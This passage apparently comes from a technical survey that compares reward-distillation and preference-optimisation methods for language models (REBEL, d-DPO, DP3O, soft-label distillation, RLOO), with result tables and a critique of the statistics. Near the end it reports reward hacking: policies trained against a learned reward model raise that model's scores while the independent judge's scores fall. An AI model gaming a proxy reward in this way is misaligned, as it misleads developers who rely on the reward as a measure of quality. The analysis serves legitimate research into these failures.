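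Gao and colleagues explain REBEL's advantage differently. Solving the regression adjusts the update for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. The natural policy gradient, an older method, makes this adjustment explicitly. But Gao and colleagues trained with a standard optimiser for a few passes, which only approximates the regression's solution.

Training with soft labels isn't equivalent to RLOO, because the softmax limits how much an extreme score can affect the update. Sun and colleagues compare this to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rescales the rewards within each group of responses.

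### Which model the policy should stay close to

REBEL penalises movement away from the previous round's policy, so changes accumulate over rounds. A round solved exactly multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(g/β), where g is the reward gap between them. With g = 0.5 and β = 1, one round multiplies the odds by 1.65 and ten rounds multiply them by about 148. If every round measured the margin from the original reference model instead, ten exact rounds would produce the same policy as one.

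Kim and colleagues consider the accumulation a flaw because they think the policy should learn a particular distribution, the RLHF optimum for the chosen β, rather than collect as much reward as possible. Repeated REBEL updates go past that optimum, and in the limit the policy gives only the highest-scoring response. Its implicit preference probabilities, measured relative to the original reference model, all go to 0% or 100%, even for a pair on which people split 62 to 38. Average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward wouldn't notice that the policy had passed the optimum.

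They propose two remedies. The first, fixed regularisation, keeps sampling fresh responses but measures the margin from the original reference model. The second, reward calibration, keeps the previous policy as the anchor and subtracts κ log(π_t/π_ref) from each score, where κ sets the strength of the correction. If κ = β and each round is solved exactly, the two methods give the same policy. With a smaller κ, the log-ratio margin rises over the rounds and levels off at g/κ.

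Gao and colleagues had already used that subtraction, which their appendix presents as a KL penalty on the reward. Its strength was 0.05 for the summaries and OpenChat, and zero only for the Llama-3 run. The table shows how much exact rounds would multiply the odds in each case, for a gap of 0.5 and β = 1.

| Rounds | Previous policy as anchor | Previous policy, κ = 0.05 | Original reference model |
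|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 148 | 55 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 21,000 | 1.65 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 22,000 | 1.65 |

So the objection applies fully to the bare algorithm and to the Llama-3 run, but much less to the summarisation results. A limit of 22,000 to 1 is loose, but a fixed anchor with β = 0.05 would give the same one.

A moving anchor is meant to make training more stable. Gao and colleagues object to Mao and colleagues' fixed anchor because the policy can fluctuate near the starting model from one update to the next, which makes steady improvement hard to prove. This can happen only when training rounds don't fully reach their optimum, since every round with a fixed anchor has the same optimum. Real training rounds do fall short of it, so the concern is fair.

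Kim and colleagues partly answer this by proving that their remedies converge. The error in the implicit rewards shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor that falls roughly as 1/n for n pairs per round, or to the teacher's own error if that is larger. For on-policy DPO, the floor falls only as 1/√n because preference labels are random, unlike a teacher's scores. A tenfold gain in precision therefore takes about 10 times as many pairs with distillation and 100 times as many with DPO. Distillation's faster rate requires a policy that can represent the teacher's rewards exactly; otherwise, it also slows to 1/√n.

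A developer who mainly wants high reward can reasonably reply that the number of rounds is just another way to set the overall penalty, since ten exact rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one exact round with a fixed anchor at β = 0.1. The developer can stop when the KL divergence reaches a limit or when an independent evaluation stops improving. The target distribution also depends on β, which developers choose. And when a mathematics problem has one correct answer, there seems to be little reason for the policy to preserve any of the reference model's wrong answers.

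This reply holds only if the scores are right. If a bias towards short answers turns a true gap of 0.5 into −0.5, ten rounds multiply the odds of the worse response over the better one by 148. Fresh samples won't reveal the mistake, because the same teacher scores them. A fixed anchor doesn't correct the mistake, but it stops later rounds from adding to it.

### Preference distillation

*Beyond RLHF* derives a method related to REBEL from a different assumption. It assumes that there is an ideal language model, and that people choose between two responses in proportion to the probabilities this model gives the responses, each raised to the power β. If the ideal model makes one response four times as likely as another, people pick it 80% of the time at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5.

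A reward model is then a simulator of people's choices, and preference distillation trains on its probabilities instead of on labels drawn from it. Kim and colleagues present this as the soft-label loss described earlier. The original version compares the soft label with the policy's own log-odds, β log[π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)], instead of with their change from the reference model, and adds a separate KL penalty.

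Leaving out the reference model changes the target. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model makes one 1,000 times as likely because it is much shorter. REBEL's loss leaves these odds unchanged, since g = 0, while preference distillation pushes them towards 1 to 1. Preference distillation can therefore correct a bad ranking inherited from the reference model, which d-DPO may not do, but it also works against the normal tendency for any particular long text to be less probable than a short one. The KL penalty has to limit this effect.

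*Beyond RLHF* also questions REBEL's squared loss. It argues that there is no statistical reason to prefer this loss to, say, the absolute difference, whereas the soft-label loss follows from the assumed model of choice. Gao and colleagues themselves leave open whether another loss would do better. Kim and colleagues treat the loss and the anchor as separate decisions. Their on-policy preference distillation keeps the soft labels, puts the original reference model back into the log-ratio and samples new responses each round.

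### What happened over five rounds

Kim and colleagues compared these methods on general chat, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting policy, ArmoRM as the teacher and two fresh responses per prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting policy's win rate was 32.0%. Offline DPO and offline preference distillation made three passes over the data, and offline REBEL made five.

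| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation, fixed anchor | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with reward calibration | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

REBEL's win rate falls after the third round while the calibrated version's keeps rising, as Kim and colleagues predicted. But the drop is 0.9 points, and the calibrated version's best result is only 0.3 points above REBEL's best. They don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs of this experiment. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and that sample size alone gives a win rate here a standard error of about 1.7 points, although judging both policies on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

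The test also doesn't match the theory closely. The compounding argument applies to rounds that reach their targets, but REBEL's β rose from 10⁻⁶ in the first round to 10⁻² in the third and stayed there, so the targets in the early rounds were far out of reach. Win rates also don't directly measure the predicted collapse onto a single response. Counting the distinct answers the policy gives to the same prompt would be a better check.

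Sampling fresh responses made a much larger difference than the choice of anchor. Even after its decline, on-policy REBEL was 9 points above the offline version. Preference distillation gained 7.5 points and DPO gained 4. DPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate, although it used only hard labels from the same teacher. Without the length adjustment, preference distillation was slightly ahead of DPO, at 44.1% to 43.5%. The soft labels used in preference distillation were fairly close to hard labels, because Kim and colleagues first multiplied the teacher's scores by 100.

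## How the methods compare on ordinary preference data

Reward distillation has no consistent advantage over DPO on ordinary offline data, with no flipped labels or length bias added. The best distillation methods beat DPO by two or three points, but in the largest experiment the squared loss trails DPO by seven to ten points.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of d-DPO against DPO starts both policies from the same model and trains them on the same preference pairs. The teacher should be no larger than the policy and should be trained only on those pairs. If the teacher is larger or trained on additional data, d-DPO may win only because of that advantage. A fair test with such a teacher would also use it to label pairs for DPO, since developers who have one could do the same.

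Each method also needs its own value of β, because the penalty works differently in d-DPO and DPO, so a good value for one can be bad for the other. In their summarisation test, Fisch and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 for every variant of DPO. The soft-label loss also needs a value of η. Searching over both settings usually means more training runs, and one of those runs may do well on the validation prompts by luck.

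The choice of judge can also distort the result. If the teacher is also the judge, as in one of the DRDO tests, a distilled policy can score higher by copying the teacher's mistakes, an advantage that a DPO policy trained on human labels doesn't have. The comparison is fairer if DPO's labels come from the same judge, but then it only measures how well each method raises that judge's scores.

Detecting small differences between methods requires many test prompts, and MT-Bench has too few. When Sun and colleagues tracked policies through training, the average reward and win rate rose clearly, but the MT-Bench score fluctuated too much to be informative.

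The choice of test prompts also matters. Sun and colleagues trained one policy on real users' prompts and another on synthetic prompts. On held-out user prompts, the policy trained on real prompts had a win rate of 70.5% against the supervised model, compared with 67.3% for the policy trained on synthetic prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the synthetic-prompt policy was ahead, 73.3% to 71.6%, but that difference is within the margins of error.

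### Early tests of the squared loss

Mao and colleagues reported in February 2024 that their version of the squared loss beat methods that use only the order of the responses, including DPO. They tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on assistant dialogues and summaries. They trained a reward model on human comparisons, sampled several responses to each prompt from the supervised model, and trained the policy on pairs of these responses. They wanted to sample from the policy during training but lacked the computing power.

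Mao and colleagues' method differs from DPO in how it weights pairs as well as in its use of reward gaps. They worried that many of the pairs would be easy and would slow training, so they replaced the ordinary average over pairs with a formula that emphasises large errors. At their setting, a pair with a loss of 1 counts about 148 (e⁵) times as much as a pair on the same prompt with a loss of 0. A win over DPO could therefore come from the reward gaps or from the extra weight on pairs with large errors.

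Fisch and colleagues ran a more direct test on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, this time without skewing the data. The judge was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model separate from the teacher. The DPO opponent was their best DPO policy. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
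| DPO against the supervised model | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| d-DPO against the supervised model | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| e-DPO against the supervised model | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |

d-DPO and DPO tied exactly. e-DPO, which uses several teachers, won 2.8 points more often than it lost, but it would take about 4,700 test prompts to distinguish a lead of that size from chance at the usual 5% level. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. It describes the gains from distillation on unbiased data as "modest but consistent", which for d-DPO rests on a 1.4-point higher win rate against the supervised model.

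The length-bias test is consistent with this interpretation. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage for d-DPO over DPO when the longer summary was preferred in 60% of pairs, the level closest to their unselected data.

### Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on public benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each on a set of chat conversations, then started both the policy and the teacher from the fine-tuned model. The policy and teacher learned from the same UltraFeedback comparisons, so the teacher had no advantage in size or data. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) with and without the adjustment for length, and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

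| Method | Mistral, adjusted | Llama, adjusted | Mistral, raw | Llama, raw | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| d-DPO | 16.6 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| DP3O | 17.6 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

d-DPO beats DPO in only one of the six columns, the length-adjusted win rate with Mistral. DP3O, with its mix of soft and hard labels, does better. Its length-adjusted win rate is 2.5 points above DPO's with Mistral and 1.1 points above with Llama, but it ties with DPO on MT-Bench and falls slightly behind on the raw Llama win rate. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval win rate in this range has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. None of these differences is convincing alone, and Zhang and colleagues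 give no intervals.

Zhang and colleagues also took their baseline results, including those for DPO, from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, so the DPO and DP3O policies may differ in training code, batch size or amount of tuning. That paper came out slightly before d-DPO, so they presumably trained the d-DPO policies themselves. DP3O's lead over d-DPO, 1.0 and 2.0 points after the length adjustment, is therefore probably the better controlled comparison. They excluded baselines that normalise for length, such as SimPO, so the table can't show whether DP3O beats the strongest offline methods.

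They then tested the policies on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The next table gives the percentage scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the average over all six.

| Method | Mistral, average | Mistral, MMLU | Mistral, GSM8K | Llama, average | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 57.3 | 60.1 | 28.1 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 46.3 |
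| DPO | 59.2 | 58.5 | 21.8 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 38.7 |
| IPO | 59.1 | 60.2 | 27.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 22.7 |
| d-DPO | 58.5 | 58.1 | 24.2 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| DP3O | 60.2 | 58.1 | 23.5 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 43.3 |

DP3O has the highest average with both models and leads on four of the six benchmarks. However, it has the lowest MMLU score with both models, and on GSM8K it does worse than the supervised model it started from. These results contradict the paper's claim that DP3O outperforms every other method on all six benchmarks. Most of its improvement over the supervised model comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where its score rises by 12 to 14 points.

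All the methods in the table lowered GSM8K scores, but d-DPO and DP3O lowered them less than DPO did with both models. It is doubtful that their finite target margins explain this, even though a finite margin limits how far training moves the policy. IPO also has a finite target, yet it lost only 1 point with Mistral and almost 24 with Llama.

Distillation takes longer than DPO because it needs a teacher. In the controlled experiments with 2.8-billion-parameter models, training on four graphics processors took 0.92 hours for DPO, 1.54 for d-DPO and 1.55 for DP3O. DP3O took 68% longer than DPO but 42% less time than iterative DPO, which took 2.67 hours. With Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the time.

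*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a teacher to help train small models, because win-or-loss labels often give them too little guidance. It adds a reward to the DPO objective from the teacher's value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This extra reward leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged, so it isn't meant to supply the finite target for the policy's margins that DPO lacks. The method doesn't require generating new responses, and the paper reports consistent improvements across benchmarks and model sizes.

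### Llama 3 with a synthetic judge

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, in place of human annotators, both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. They started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each generated several responses to 120,000 prompts from real users, and the reward model scored them. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and a random response as rejected. DPO used only these labels, while the distillation methods used the exact scores.

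The table gives each policy's win rate (%) against the supervised model, as scored by the judge, on 1,024 held-out user prompts and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter figures are averages over three training runs, shown with 95% intervals. The 70-billion-parameter figures come from one run each. "Learned teacher" means a reward model trained on the preference pairs, and KTO is a method that doesn't need paired responses.

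| Method | Responses per prompt | 8B, user prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, user prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 2 | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO, offline | 2 | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO, offline | 2 | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Soft labels, offline | 2 | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Soft labels, offline | 4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
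| Squared loss, offline | 2 | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Squared loss, offline | 4 | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Soft labels, fresh samples | 4 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared loss, fresh samples | 4 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Soft labels, fresh samples, learned teacher | 4 | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Squared loss, fresh samples, learned teacher | 4 | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

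d-DPO, which uses the squared loss on two offline responses, scores 7 to 10 points below DPO in every column. The problem seems to be how the squared loss weights errors, since the soft-label loss used the same teacher scores and roughly matched DPO. As the earlier calculations showed, pairs with large gaps dominate the squared loss. A bad teacher can't explain the deficit, because the teacher's scores are also the measure of success.

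However, the soft-label method may have matched DPO because the two were nearly the same. This would be the case if the best η was near the top of the range that Sun and colleagues searched, where soft labels are almost hard labels.

This experiment also had none of the label noise that is the main reason to expect distillation to help. The judge always labelled its highest-scoring response as the winner, so DPO never trained on a mistaken label or a minority verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, where about 30% of the labels disagreed with the judge's ranking, d-DPO slightly outperformed DPO. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but both results fit the idea that a teacher helps mainly by averaging out noise.

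The intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from three runs tested on the same prompts and so don't account for the choice of prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO again, as the first round of a longer experiment, its win rate on user prompts was 68.0% instead of 70.5%. Differences of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret, but the squared loss does worse by a margin too large and too consistent to dismiss as noise.

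Although a teacher can score extra responses with little compute, going from two offline responses per prompt to four made no consistent difference in this setting. The soft-label win rates changed by less than 2 points. With the squared loss, the win rate on user prompts fell 3 points for the smaller model and rose 4 for the larger one, while the AlpacaEval results barely changed.

Sampling responses from the current policy improved results with both losses at both model sizes. With soft labels, the gains over training on four offline responses were 4.5 to 8.6 points. With the squared loss, they were 11 to 18 points for the smaller model but only about 2.5 for the larger one. In the 70-billion-parameter runs, the policies were trained on at most 16,000 prompts, or 13% of the dataset, and still beat offline policies trained on all of it.

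With fresh samples, the squared loss is equivalent to RLOO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section. Several of the large RLOO runs crashed, while all the soft-label runs were stable. Soft labels also raised the reward faster and moved the policy away from the reference model more slowly. These results fit the earlier point that extreme scores can produce very large updates under the squared loss. But each 70-billion-parameter figure comes from one run, so some of RLOO's deficit of 7 to 9 points may be due to chance or poorly chosen settings.

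Zhang and colleagues also found a small benefit from soft labels on fresh samples. When they replaced the hard labels in iterative DPO with soft labels from the same teacher, the final win rate in their controlled experiments rose from 72.7% to 74.3%.

Sun and colleagues next ran three rounds of training, using the policy from each round as the starting point and reference model for the next. For the offline methods, they also generated and scored new responses in each round. The table shows win rates (%) against the original supervised model, on user prompts first and AlpacaEval second.

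| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline, 8B | 68.0 / 68.6 | 76.1 / 81.2 | 83.0 / 84.5 |
| Soft labels, offline, 70B | 75.9 / 79.3 | 85.2 / 88.1 | 90.3 / 92.2 |
| Soft labels, fresh samples, 70B | 85.7 / 85.5 | 88.3 / 88.0 | 90.1 / 93.8 |

Every method kept improving with repeated training. After three rounds, the offline and fresh-sample versions of the soft-label method scored nearly the same, so regenerating the data between rounds recovered most of the benefit of sampling throughout. On user prompts, DPO gained 15 points and offline soft labels gained 14, which suggests that repeated training helps whether the policy learns from scores or labels. The models differed in size, so the two gains can't be compared more closely. The same reward model guided every round and measured all of these gains, so they could include growing exploitation of its flaws.

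**The quality of the teacher.** In practice, developers with human labels can't ask the annotators to score every new response, so Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it as the teacher in place of the judge. The resulting policies barely improved on the supervised model, with win rates between 52% and 59%, far below offline DPO on the same pairs. There was clear reward hacking, as the reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell.

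This result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that iterative DPO with a learned teacher beat offline DPO on data without flipped labels. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues generated responses in three large rounds, while Sun and colleagues generated and scored new responses at every step, which gave the policy more chances to react to the teacher's errors. Sun and colleagues expect less reward hacking with only a few rounds.

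They didn't test offline distillation from the learned teacher, which is the most relevant case for d-DPO. A policy trained on a fixed set of responses has less opportunity to exploit the teacher's mistakes, so the failure with fresh samples doesn't establish how well d-DPO would have done.

Sun and colleagues recommend that developers with a strong reward model use soft labels to train on fresh samples over repeated rounds, and that developers with enough human annotators use soft labels to train offline, collecting new comparisons for each round. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second, because offline soft labels had no clear advantage over DPO.

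### Use in released models

According to Sun and colleagues, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, its 2024 chat model, offline with the soft-label loss on pairs of responses. It trained a later model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, with RLOO. RLOO is equivalent to the squared loss on fresh samples, so whether this counts as distillation depends on how one defines the term.

Sun and colleagues also mention two prominent models from other companies. Meta trained Llama 3 offline in repeated rounds, with new preference data for each. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. These examples show which methods developers found practical at scale, but not which loss is better, since a finished model also depends on its data and other stages of training.

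### The offline results side by side

The final table compares the offline results with DPO. Positive numbers favour distillation. The numbers for the helpfulness data are wins minus losses in direct comparisons. Those for UltraFeedback are differences in length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, and those for the user prompts are differences in win rates against the supervised model. All the base models date from 2024 or earlier.

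| Test | Data | Base model | Teacher | Judge | Difference from DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisch and colleagues | Anthropic helpfulness | Probably PaLM-2-XS | One reward model for d-DPO, several for e-DPO | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | d-DPO 0.0; e-DPO +2.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Same size and same labels as the policy | GPT-4 Turbo | d-DPO +1.5; DP3O +2.5 |
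| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | Same size and same labels as the policy | GPT-4 Turbo | d-DPO −0.9; DP3O +1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | User prompts, synthetic labels | Llama 3 8B | The judge itself | Nemotron-4-340B-RM | Squared loss −7.2; soft labels −1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | User prompts, synthetic labels | Llama 3 70B | The judge itself | Nemotron-4-340B-RM | Squared loss −9.6; soft labels −3.0 |
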